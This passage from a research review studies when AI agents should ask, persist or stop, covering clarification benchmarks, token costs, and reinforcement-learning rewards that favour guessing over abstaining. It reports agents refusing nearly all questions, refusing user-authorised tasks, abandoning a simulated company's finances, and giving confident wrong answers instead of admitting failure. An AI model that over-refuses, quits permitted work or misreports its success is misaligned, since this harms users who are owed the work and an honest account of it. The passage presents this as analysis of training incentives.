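| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

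Three of the four models tested on both benchmarks rarely asked questions on coding tasks. Some of the time this was sensible, because agents can recover many details from the code. In 35 of the 100 coding versions, agents succeeded reliably despite the missing detail. But GPT-5.2, which asked in most runs, gained 22 percentage points, so the other models probably missed some useful questions.

Pu and colleagues deliberately excluded the clearest cases of an agent competently doing the wrong task. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, it becomes a clear request for all users. Agents reliably complete such requests, and the researchers discarded a task when a model judged that they had done so. This is reasonable in a test of whether agents ask questions, since nothing in the request would prompt one. But it also means that the results provide little evidence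 about misreadings that neither the wording nor the environment reveals.

Agents seem to notice a missing detail more easily than vague wording. In a smaller comparison, Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong guess, while deleting a detail could make the gap more obvious.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, reached a similar conclusion with short programming problems. They created 2,250 tasks by writing three unclear versions of each of 750 problems. One version left out the goal, one left out a technical condition, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89.0 per cent of problems when given the missing information and 8.9 per cent without it. Its success rate was lowest, at 6.7 per cent, on the versions with vague terms. GPT-4o did not ask for the information in this comparison, so the gap is an upper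 limit on how much asking questions could improve its success rate.

The main experiment tested how well eleven models and coding agents asked clarifying questions, which a scripted user answered. All had instructions to clarify the task, so the results do not show how often they would ask unprompted. GPT-5-Coder got 95 per cent of the missing conditions and Claude Opus 4.1 got 93 per cent. Codex with GPT-5 got 75 per cent, but Aider, another coding scaffold running GPT-5, got only 40 per cent. The scaffold may affect questioning as much as the model does.

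### Larger projects and newer models

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 341 games, small applications and websites for agents to build. The agent starts with a request of about 13 tokens, while the full requirements run to about 2,380. Simulated users answer its questions, some precisely, some vaguely and some changing their minds.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol then built the software from one of three descriptions: the short request, a requirements document that the model wrote without asking anything, or one written after asking questions. The scores were 0.45, 0.54 and 0.94, respectively, on the application tasks; 0.27, 0.38 and 0.66 on the websites; and 0.01, 0.27 and 0.42 on the games.

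Writing down the requirements helped even when the agent asked no questions, so part of the benefit comes from planning. Asking questions helped further, but that gain may be larger than it would be in ordinary work. The simulated user answered from a full set of requirements, which a language model had reconstructed from materials that included the benchmarks' marking criteria and test cases. The agent may therefore have learned from the answers what the graders would check, which a real customer could not have told it.

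### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses value when it arrives later. They took 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, turned off the question tool and inserted the missing detail at a set point, as if the user had just remembered it. They defined each point as a percentage of the actions the model normally needed with complete instructions.

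The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one success in three attempts. The agent lacked information about what to produce in the "goal" tasks and about which data or tool to use in the "source" tasks.

| When the detail arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Source, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the request | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| At 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| At 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
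| At 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| At 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| At 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents had to learn the goal almost immediately. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 per cent point is the first or second action. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal at the 90 per cent point still raised success from 46 to 71 per cent, probably because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that any answer after the middle of a run does worse than no answer. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

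In another 300 sessions, the agents could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider those points too late for questions about the goal. But the sessions used simulated office tasks from TheAgentCompany. Agents mostly failed these tasks even with complete instructions, and the timing of an answer made little difference.

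The same study comes closest to measuring work wasted after a misreading. For each run, the researchers counted the agent's actions before it received the answer, leaving out those that also appeared in a run with complete instructions. On the office tasks, the share of such actions rose from zero when the answer came 10 per cent of the way through to 21.7 per cent when it came 90 per cent of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

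These figures are upper limits, since an action missing from the other run may still have given the agent useful information. They also include ordinary variation between runs. On MCP-Atlas, 38 per cent of actions already counted as wasted 10 per cent of the way through the run.

### Missing information and token use

Early evidence that models use more tokens when a request has gaps came from single questions, with no tools and no one to ask. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* used several sets of questions, the largest of which was made by removing one number from each of 582 school-level arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on the incomplete problems and 1,226 on the originals. It pointed out the gap only 16.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which had no such training, wrote about 200 tokens on either version and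 pointed out the gap 46.9 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's o1 also wrote more than twice as much on the incomplete problems, but it pointed out the gap 55.7 per cent of the time, more often than any other model. These models date from early 2025 or before. The results also do not apply directly to agents, which can search files for a missing fact and so may put the extra tokens to good use.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured how a less detailed request affects an agent's cost. He gave Kimi K3 five repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each described in twelve ways. The descriptions included a full specification of roughly 560 to 940 tokens, versions with sections removed, a bare "user story" of about 110 to 150 tokens, the raw output of a failing test, and the solution itself. He ran each description 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total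 of 2,700 runs.

Replacing the full specification with the user story raised the cost by an estimated 29.7 per cent across five tasks. With so few tasks the estimate is uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to 66.8 per cent. The largest rise was 115 per cent, for a bug in the data library xarray that silently changes the type of stored numbers. The other four rises averaged about 18 per cent: 13 per cent for a task in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 16 and 24 per cent for two in the astronomy library astropy, and 21 per cent for one in the web framework Django.

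Longer task descriptions were not always better. Removing the assumptions, the edge cases or the formal requirements had no measurable effect on cost, but removing the concrete examples of correct behaviour increased the number of steps by about 7 per cent. Excluding the description that contained the solution, the raw test output, which shows exactly what fails but doesn't explain it, had the lowest cost at low reasoning effort on four of the five tasks.

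The shorter descriptions had no measurable effect on the success rate, which was at least 98 per cent on four tasks and 86 per cent on the Django task. The extra spending therefore went mostly towards working out what the user had left unsaid, which the agent usually did correctly. The results don't show how much an agent spends after getting this wrong.

None of the studies discussed here measures how many tokens an agent uses after misreading an instruction. Gulati and colleagues count actions but not tokens, and Smékal counts tokens on tasks that the agent mostly solved. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count steps. In their study, asking questions improved Sonnet 4's results but didn't shorten its runs, which averaged 75 steps when it asked and 65 when it didn't. A direct measurement would have to identify the step at which an agent commits to a wrong reading, then count the tokens it uses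 until someone corrects it or the run ends.

### What a question costs

Questions interrupt the user and delay the work, and too many make people trust the agent less. Pu and colleagues name all three drawbacks but don't measure them. They do report the gain in success per question, which shows how many questions can be unnecessary. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run as Sonnet 4.5, and both gained 32 points. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was busy, it asked fewer questions and gained less.

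Agents also ask for information they could find in the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents asked which files to change in 9 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched for the file locations even after receiving them. It asked about six questions per task, while Sonnet 4 asked four and learned nearly as much, because it looked at the code first.

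Li, Wu and Chang count how many turns of conversation an agent needs to obtain each missing condition. GPT-5-Coder needed an average of 1.5, partly because it put several questions in one message, and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. The average leaves out conditions that the agent never obtained, so it can be low even when the agent fails to obtain most of them. CodeLlama averaged 1.6 turns but obtained only 39 per cent of the missing conditions.

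Even recent models ask many unhelpful questions. In the tests by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, only 20 to 33 per cent of questions produced a new requirement, depending on the model. With vague users, GPT-5.6 Sol typically kept asking for 14 or 15 rounds, though only 8 per cent of its questions to them produced a new requirement. This is also a kind of false continuation, since the agent keeps asking after the answers have stopped helping. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to ask about the kinds of missing information that most affect success.

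No study here counts minutes of a person's time or hours of waiting. The users are simulated, so they answer at once and never lose patience. Operators therefore have to estimate these costs themselves. If *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *W* the cost of discovering this later and *A* the cost of asking, then a question that settles the matter is worthwhile when

*pW* > *A*

Suppose a question takes two minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, so *A* is $2. In the example of the inactive accounts, the tokens up to step 40 cost about $4. If that were the only loss, the agent should ask only when its guess is more likely wrong than right. If someone must also spend half an hour finding and undoing the mistake, *W* rises to $34, and the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess exceeds about 6 per cent. At these prices, the main benefit of asking is avoiding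 a wrong result, with saved tokens a minor one.

Asking can be worse than guessing when the reply is slow. If the agent asks at step 3 of an overnight run and stops until someone replies in the morning, no work gets done overnight. If its guess would have been right, asking has the same effect as a false abort. The agent could instead write the backup and logging code, which is the same under both readings, and wait for the reply before deleting anything. This requires a scaffold that can deliver a question while the agent keeps working, which the basic loop does not do.

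## Why training rewards can favour carrying on

Besides overconfidence, another possible reason an agent may keep going when it should stop is that its training did not reward stopping. Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result passes a check. Part of the argument against outcome rewards is simple mathematics, but applying it to real agents relies on assumptions and on experiments with small models.

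### When another attempt is worth its cost

An agent should make another attempt if the chance *p* that it succeeds, multiplied by the value *V* of success, exceeds its cost *c*:

*pV* > *c*

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that an agent's task is feasible. Each attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time if the task is feasible, and never if it isn't. Success is worth $10 and an attempt costs $0.50, so an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 5 per cent. The first attempt's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent.

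Every failure makes it more likely that the task is infeasible. After *n* failures, the chance that it is feasible is

*f* = (0.8 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.2)

and the next attempt succeeds with a chance of 0.3*f*.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is feasible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected gain from the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% | $1.90 |
| 4 | 49% | 14.7% | $0.97 |
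| 8 | 18.7% | 5.6% | $0.06 |
| 9 | 13.9% | 4.2% | –$0.08 |

The agent should therefore make a ninth attempt but not a tenth. The $4.50 it has spent by then should not affect the decision, because the agent cannot recover it. The failures matter only as evidence about the task.

Here the agent only needs to consider the next attempt when deciding whether to continue. The chance of success falls after every failure, so if the next attempt is not worth making, no later one will be.

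Even this ideal rule makes both kinds of error. It spends $4.50 on every infeasible task, and it abandons some feasible tasks after nine failures, about 3 per cent of all tasks.

The stopping point also depends on the estimates. If each attempt costs ten cents more than the last, as can happen when the context grows, the agent should stop after six failures. If it starts out 99 per cent sure that the task is feasible, it should continue under the same rule until it has failed 18 times. An overconfident agent can therefore waste money even when it weighs costs and benefits correctly.

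Real attempts are rarely this uniform. An agent may learn from a failed attempt and do better on the next one, or a single error message may show that the task is impossible.

### Rewards that give nothing for stopping

Now suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for either failing or stopping, with no penalty for using tokens. If the agent has a chance *q* of eventually succeeding, continuing gives an average reward of *q* and stopping gives 0, so stopping is never better than continuing. In the example above, even a hundredth attempt would be worthwhile, because the chance of success never reaches zero.

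Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a similar result for answering questions. If a correct answer scores 1 and every other response, including "I don't know", scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Their proof assumes some response to each question scores 1. On an impossible task, no response scores 1, so continuing and stopping both score 0.

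An outcome reward does not directly reward work on infeasible tasks. The agent would have to learn to persist on feasible tasks, where persistence is sometimes rewarded, and carry the habit over to infeasible ones. This transfer is an assumption, and it is most plausible when the two kinds of task look alike to the agent.

The reward does not necessarily favour long runs either. A wrong result submitted after two steps gets the same reward of 0 as one submitted after 200, so an agent might guess and finish. Longer runs increase the expected reward only if the extra steps raise the chance of success.

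### Charging for tokens and paying for stopping

Penalising token use restores a reason to stop. If a reward of 1 represents the $10 in the example, a penalty of 0.05 per attempt represents the $0.50 cost, and the best policy is again to stop after nine failures. A penalty above 0.24 would exceed the first attempt's chance of success, so the best policy would be never to start, even though four in five tasks are feasible.

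Length penalties are deductions of this kind, and their effect depends on which runs they apply to. Suppose success earns 1, and a developer deducts 0.05 per attempt only when a run succeeds. A failed run then earns 0 however long it is, while success on the 19th attempt still earns 0.05. The agent should therefore keep trying through the 19th attempt, so the penalty shortens successful runs but does little about long failures. A step limit has a similar weakness, since it doesn't penalise any step before the limit.

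A developer can also pay the agent for stopping. Suppose it receives a reward *a* whenever it stops and says so, and can still collect this after another failed attempt. Trying again is then worthwhile when

*p*(1 − *a*) > *c*

With a penalty of 0.05 per attempt and a stopping reward of 0.5, the chance of success needed to justify another attempt rises from 5 to 10 per cent, and the agent should stop after six failures. With a stopping reward of 0.8, the chance needed is 25 per cent, so the agent should not attempt the task at all.

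If there is no penalty for using tokens, however, any stopping reward below 1 gives the agent a reason to keep trying, because it can always stop and collect the reward later. The reward encourages the agent to report honestly at the end of a run, but not to stop sooner.

By contrast, rewarding abstention only when the task is infeasible does not change the stopping point in the example. The agent receives the same reward for abstaining on an infeasible task whether it stops now or later, so the token penalty alone determines when to stop.

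This changes if the agent must choose once between a single attempt and stopping. If token use isn't penalised, the attempt earns 0.24 on average. Stopping earns 0.2*a*, where *a* is the reward for correct abstention, because one task in five is infeasible. Setting *a* above 1.2 would therefore teach the agent to give up immediately. The developer also has to know which training tasks are infeasible, which is easier for tasks made impossible on purpose than for ordinary work.

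### Experiments that change the reward

Several experiments test whether rewards affect how often a model admits failure. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained two models on puzzles in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The training rewarded a refusal no more than a wrong answer. The share of failures in which Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer instead of refusing rose from 65.5 per cent before training to 99 per cent afterwards. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 78.6 to 95.0 per cent.

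The outcome-reward argument predicts this, but the habit hardly carried over to sudoku, which was not part of the training. The share on sudoku fell from 89.4 to 85.0 per cent for the smaller model and rose from 80.5 to 83.0 per cent for the larger one. These results give little support to the assumption that persistence transfers from one kind of task to another, although both models already rarely refused on sudoku.

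Guan and colleagues then scored a correct answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer –1. Wrong answers fell to 23 per cent of the larger model's failures but stayed at 99 per cent of the smaller model's. The researchers suggest that models refuse so rarely during training that they seldom receive the reward for refusing. They therefore copied failed attempts, replaced the final answer with a refusal and added the copies to the training data. This lowered the share of wrong answers among failures to 7 per cent for the smaller model and 1 per cent for the larger one, and both solved slightly more number puzzles than before training. On sudoku, the larger model's success rate fell from 50.8 to 44.9 per cent, so some of its new refusals may have been false aborts.

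A model can learn to refuse but still write at length before doing so. Guan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate recorded solutions and refusals. On the hardest number puzzles, this version refused in about 80 per cent of its failures but wrote an average of 9,133 tokens. The version trained with the changed reward alone averaged 7,042 tokens, although it almost never refused. The version trained with both the changed reward and the added refusals averaged 6,156. The imitation-trained model also refused 95 per cent of the sudoku puzzles and solved none, while the original model had solved 47 per cent.

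Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, isolated the effect of the training tasks more cleanly. They trained four models on competition maths problems and found that standard training could reduce refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80 per cent. In a second version of the training, they replaced 10 per cent of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" as an answer to those. On a test set of 246 unanswerable problems, three models went from refusing at most 2 per cent to refusing between 73 and 90 per cent. The smallest model still refused only 1 per cent.

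Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most five percentage points on four of the five test sets. On the fifth, which has only 40 problems, it fell by three to ten points. These losses include both ordinary mistakes and false aborts. Some false aborts may come from the training data, because about 13 per cent of the supposedly unanswerable problems in a hand-checked sample had not been altered correctly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in the training stage before reinforcement learning, to avoid biasing a small model towards answering or abstaining.

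### A reward for refusing in search agents

The models in those experiments wrote a single response without tools. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia over several steps before answering or refusing. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, while the researchers varied the reward for refusing. Some agents first learned from 5,000 example runs by a stronger model, and others went straight to reinforcement learning.

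| Example runs first | Reward for refusing | Refused | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| No | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | – |
| Yes | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Yes | 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Yes | 0.8 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |
| Yes | Set for each question | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

Without a reward for refusing, the agents almost always answered, as the theory predicts. With a reward of 0.05, refusing should be worthwhile only when the chance of a correct answer is below 5 per cent, yet the agent without example runs refused nearly everything. This is probably because refusing is easy to learn, while an agent that has not yet learned to search well often fails when it tries to answer. Once it refuses every question, it is never rewarded for a correct answer, so it does not learn to answer. Lin and colleagues'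 small model collapsed in the same way when they trained it with rewards alone.

In the last row, Zhang and colleagues based the reward for refusing on how often the model had answered each question correctly before this training. The reward started at 1 − *s*^0.2, where *s* is the measured success rate. The starting reward was 0.13 for a question that the model had got right half the time and 0.45 for one that it had got right 5 per cent of the time. The researchers adjusted these rewards during training if the model refused more or less often than expected.

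The adjusted reward lost fewer correct answers than the fixed one. Compared with no reward for refusing, a fixed reward of 0.2 added about 23 refusals per 100 questions and reduced correct answers by about six. The adjusted reward added 18 refusals and reduced correct answers by about two. If most of the lost answers became refusals, false aborts made up about a quarter of the additional refusals with the fixed reward and an eighth with the adjusted one.

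These are the closest results to the agents in this report, but the questions had answers, and the main results count refusals and correct answers rather than searches. They show that a reward can change how a run ends, but not that it changes how long the agent works before then.

### A length effect in GRPO

One common training method may favour longer failures through the way it handles response length. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same question. Training then makes the tokens in responses with above-average rewards more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the original method divides each response's effect by its length. Leaving out details that do not affect the argument, the push on each token is

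(*R* − *m*) / (*s* × *L*)

where *R* is the response's reward, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *L* is the number of tokens in the response. The table applies this to a group of four responses, of which one is correct.

| Response | Reward | Tokens | Push per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 2,000 | +0.87 |
| Short wrong answer | 0 | 1,000 | –0.58 |
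| Long wrong answer | 0 | 10,000 | –0.06 |
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | –5.8 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token of the short one, so training favours longer wrong answers. It also favours shorter correct answers, because their tokens receive a larger boost. The formula implies that the refusal fares worst per token, but Liu, Chen and colleagues did not test refusals.

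If all four responses fail, every reward equals the mean, so every push is zero. With GRPO and an outcome reward, the model therefore learns nothing from a task it never solves, whether the task is infeasible or merely too hard. Any habit of persisting on such tasks must have another source.

To test the length effect, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths questions with the original method and with a revised one called Dr. GRPO. With the original method, responses kept getting longer even after improvement had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test questions substantially shorter. But it removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not show how much of the change came from removing the division by length. The researchers also found the division by length in five open-source implementations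 of PPO, an older training method whose formula does not include it.

Other papers support this mechanism but differ on how large its effect is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports longer responses under GRPO and links them to training on incorrect answers. Models trained with a simpler method wrote longer responses when they learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when they learned from correct ones only. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), hard training questions make responses longer until the model can solve most of them, because they produce more wrong answers.

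*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), however, says the effect is not very significant in GRPO, because correct and incorrect answers generally balance each other. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that weighs whole responses instead of single tokens, and proposes a version of GSPO that corrects it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested single answers to maths questions, so their experiment does not establish the effect for agents that work through many steps. In agents, the effect would also depend on whether the training software counts tool results, which the model did not write, as part of the record's length. A corrected method would remove this bias, but the basic incentive to carry on would remain because stopping would still earn no reward.

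### Benchmarks that give no credit for stopping

Benchmarks can create the same incentive if developers use them as training rewards or to choose which version of a model to release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four widely used tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and arithmetic.

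*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes a similar argument about the agent benchmarks AgentBench, WebArena and GAIA. All three score the final result, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly does as well as one that checks it. In WebArena, extra checking can push an agent past the step limit and leave it with no credit.

That example also shows that these benchmarks do not simply favour long runs, since a step limit penalises slow work. Some accidentally reward inaction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a study in which an agent that returned empty responses scored 38 per cent on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o.

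Their experiment does not show that benchmarks caused the behaviour they observed. They gave seven models 144 simulated office and server tasks. The baseline instruction ended "Do not delay", which could explain any tendency to proceed. The models also erred in opposite directions. Of 24 tasks that a user had clearly authorised, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 22 and Claude Opus 4.6 only seven. If benchmark incentives were the main cause, the models would probably err in the same direction, unless their developers had responded to the incentives very differently.

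Developers who give credit for stopping must decide what counts as stopping. When Liu and colleagues rescored their paired tasks to accept silent inaction, which they normally count as a failure, Kimi K2.5's score rose by 24.1 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed noticeably. A developer who selected models by the second score might get agents that stop without telling the user why.

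Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*. With a target of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs 9 points. (For a target of 75 per cent, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

They suggest adding such targets to benchmarks such as SWE-bench. This would discourage agents from submitting bad repairs, but not necessarily from running for a long time. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of its repair and faces a 90 per cent target could improve its score by testing further, provided that the scoring doesn't penalise token use. If it can't become more certain, it should withhold a repair that would probably have worked. The scoring would need to penalise token use to limit long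 runs, and set the target at a sensible level to limit how many good repairs are withheld.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Leading agents probably do not learn from outcome rewards alone. Developers can add length penalties, rewards for asking questions or human ratings, and laboratories rarely publish the full rewards behind their main products. Claude Code often stops to ask for clarification, and GPT-5 reliably gave up in Liu and colleagues' tests when a critical tool failed. Training that never rewarded stopping would be unlikely to produce such behaviour.

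Human feedback could encourage an agent either to carry on or to stop. A person who sees the bill may rate a long, fruitless run poorly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that raters tend to prefer confident responses that complete the task, but the research they cite is about models agreeing too readily with users, which is a different behaviour from persisting through a long run.

Imitation could produce the same behaviour without any reward. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to copy example runs, and if they keep only completed ones, none of the examples shows an agent stopping before the task is done. Zhang and colleagues' agent refused none of the test questions after training on example runs without refusals. When 10 to 30 per cent of the examples were refusals, it refused 11 to 13 per cent of the time.

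The effect of the examples can also outlast later training. Zhang and colleagues made 30 per cent of the reinforcement-learning questions unanswerable. The agent that had started without example runs then refused 52 per cent of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2 to 30.5 per cent. After training on the same questions, the agent that had first learned from examples refused only 1.8 per cent.

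To isolate the effect of rewards on wasted work, researchers could train copies of one agent from the same starting point, with and without a penalty for token use and a reward for correct abstention. They would need to count how many steps each copy takes on infeasible tasks after meeting the obstacle, and how many feasible tasks it abandons. The training experiments described here mainly measure whether a model refuses, so they don't show how much of an agent's persistence comes from its rewards.

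## How instructions and earlier steps affect persistence

How long a model keeps working on a task depends partly on general habits from training and partly on what it reads during the run, including its standing instructions and the record of its earlier steps. Researchers have varied the record in controlled experiments, but most advice on instructions comes from developers reporting what worked for them.

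### Instructions to keep going

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends three reminders for agents that run on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The first is to keep going until the user's request is completely resolved, and to end the turn only when sure the problem is solved. OpenAI includes this persistence reminder because the model might otherwise hand control back to the user too early. The second is to look things up with tools instead of guessing. The third, which is optional, is to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result.

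Together, the reminders raised GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified by close to 20 per cent. OpenAI does not report the persistence reminder's separate effect, though it reports that explicit planning alone raised the score by 4 per cent. The 20 per cent could be a proportional increase or a rise in percentage points. GPT-4.1 solved 55 per cent of the tasks with OpenAI's best setup. If the reminders brought it to that level, its starting score was about 46 per cent for a proportional increase, or 35 per cent for a rise in percentage points.

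The score counts solved tasks, so extra steps on tasks the agent never solves do not lower it. A reminder to persist could raise the score and still increase wasted steps.

In its highest-scoring prompt, OpenAI goes further than the reminders and tells the agent not to end its turn before solving the problem, to produce a perfect solution and to test the code many times. OpenAI also tells the agent that it already has everything it needs. That is reasonable for a benchmark of bugs that developers have already fixed, but a developer who copies the wording into an everyday agent is telling it that every task is feasible.

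Such a promise can lead an agent to waste effort. In the previous section's example of repeated attempts, near-certainty that the task was feasible doubled the number of failures that even a correctly reasoning agent should accept before giving up.

OpenAI also prints the start of one run with this prompt. The whole bug report was the misspelt word "Typerror". GPT-4.1 replied that this was too vague and listed the details it needed. Without waiting for an answer, it then listed the files in the project folder to look for clues. Looking first was sensible, but the prompt would still have forbidden the agent to stop if the folder had contained no clues.

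### Wording for more and less eagerness

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes GPT-5 as thorough by default when it gathers information. It gives developers sample instructions for reducing what OpenAI calls the model's "eagerness", so that an agent does less, and others for increasing it.

| | For less eagerness | For more eagerness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Lower | Higher |
| When to stop | Stop searching once it can act, or after two tool calls in the strictest version | Only when it is sure the problem is solved |
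| When uncertain | Search once more, then proceed | Work out the most reasonable approach and continue |
| Contact with the user | In the strictest version, report findings and open questions if it needs more time | Don't ask about assumptions, but record them for the user to read afterwards |

The strictest version limits the agent to two tool calls and lets it give an answer that "might not be fully correct". OpenAI calls such permission an escape hatch and says it makes it easier for the agent to keep its search short. These instructions save steps, but the agent may guess when it should report that it could not finish.

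The instructions for more eagerness rule out most of the clarifying questions discussed earlier, on the grounds that the agent can always adjust later. An agent can revise a draft, but it can't undo the deletion of the customer accounts in the earlier example. OpenAI therefore also recommends stating when the agent should stop and setting a different threshold of uncertainty for each tool. The threshold for checking with the user should be lower for making a payment or deleting a file than for running a search.

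Developers of the code editor Cursor, who tested GPT-5 before its release, had a prompt telling their agent to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. This instruction had helped older models, but with GPT-5 it often led to repeated searches on small tasks when the model's existing knowledge was enough. The developers softened the wording and saw better decisions about when to search, though OpenAI's account gives no figures for the effect.

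Cursor also found that GPT-5 sometimes stopped too early on longer tasks to ask for clarification or next steps, so it instructed the model to almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan. The risk was small because the editor shows changes as proposals that the user can reject, but an agent that changes a live system would need a different rule.

An agent given conflicting instructions can use up tokens before it acts. OpenAI gives the example of a medical scheduling assistant that must never book an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but must also assign urgent cases a slot without contacting the patient. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile such rules. More reasoning does little to fix the conflict, because only the developer can decide which rule should take priority.

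Controlled evidence that wording matters comes from the experiments with GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mini described earlier.

### Agents that stop too soon

Developers keep writing persistence prompts because agents also abandon unfinished work. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes a severe case in a simulation where the agent manages a company's finances month by month. GPT-5.4 explored the situation at the start, then relied on increasingly outdated information until month 27 without updating its analysis. After that, it disengaged completely until the company ran out of cash. It passed on 99.1 per cent of its opportunities to act.

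In the same benchmark, Qwen3.5-397B used forecasting and market tools throughout its run but hardly ever acted on the results, and it put off raising money until the cash was almost gone. Counting tool calls would make it look far more persistent than GPT-5.4, but it also left the important work undone. Both examples are single runs chosen to illustrate failures, so they are weak evidence of how often either failure happens. In the MAST figures given earlier, stopping too soon was less common than repeating steps.

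OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warns that GPT-5.1 may end long tasks before reaching a complete solution, but gives no rate. It suggests telling the agent to persist until it has handled the whole task "whenever feasible". Unlike the GPT-5 wording, this allows the agent to stop if the task is infeasible, although an overconfident agent will rarely conclude that it is.

The rest of the remedy makes a misunderstanding more likely. Under it, the agent should assume that a user who makes a somewhat ambiguous request wants the change. If the user asks whether to do something and the agent thinks the answer is yes, the agent should do it. A user who only wanted an opinion could return to find the work done.

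OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the newest advice, says that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. It may therefore stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. Unclear or contradictory instructions in project files can also make Astra pause early. OpenAI suggests having the agent name the file and quote the instruction that made it pause, which would help a developer tell whether the instruction or the agent's decision was at fault.

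To make Astra carry on, OpenAI suggests telling it not to settle for a partial solution to save time, effort or tokens. This instruction removes those three considerations from the previous section's rule for when to try again, so any chance of success justifies another attempt. A companion prompt excludes clearly destructive or irreversible actions, but it doesn't exclude a long, fruitless search.

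But Astra can also work too long at the end of a task. On small coding tasks, it tends to run broader tests than the change requires. OpenAI suggests repeating or extending tests only after a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern. A single setting for persistence would not fix both problems, because the agent needs to persist more early on, by asking fewer questions, and less later, by running fewer tests.

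Newer scaffolds can also make questions less disruptive. By default, Astra tends to ask questions without stopping work, and users can send it corrections while it is running. The overnight agent described earlier could then ask what "inactive" means and write its backup code while it waits. OpenAI also suggests finishing all the authorised work before asking for approval, so the user has something concrete to review. This reduces interruptions when the agent has understood the request, but if the agent has misread it, more work is wasted before anyone sees the mistake.

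### How earlier errors affect later steps

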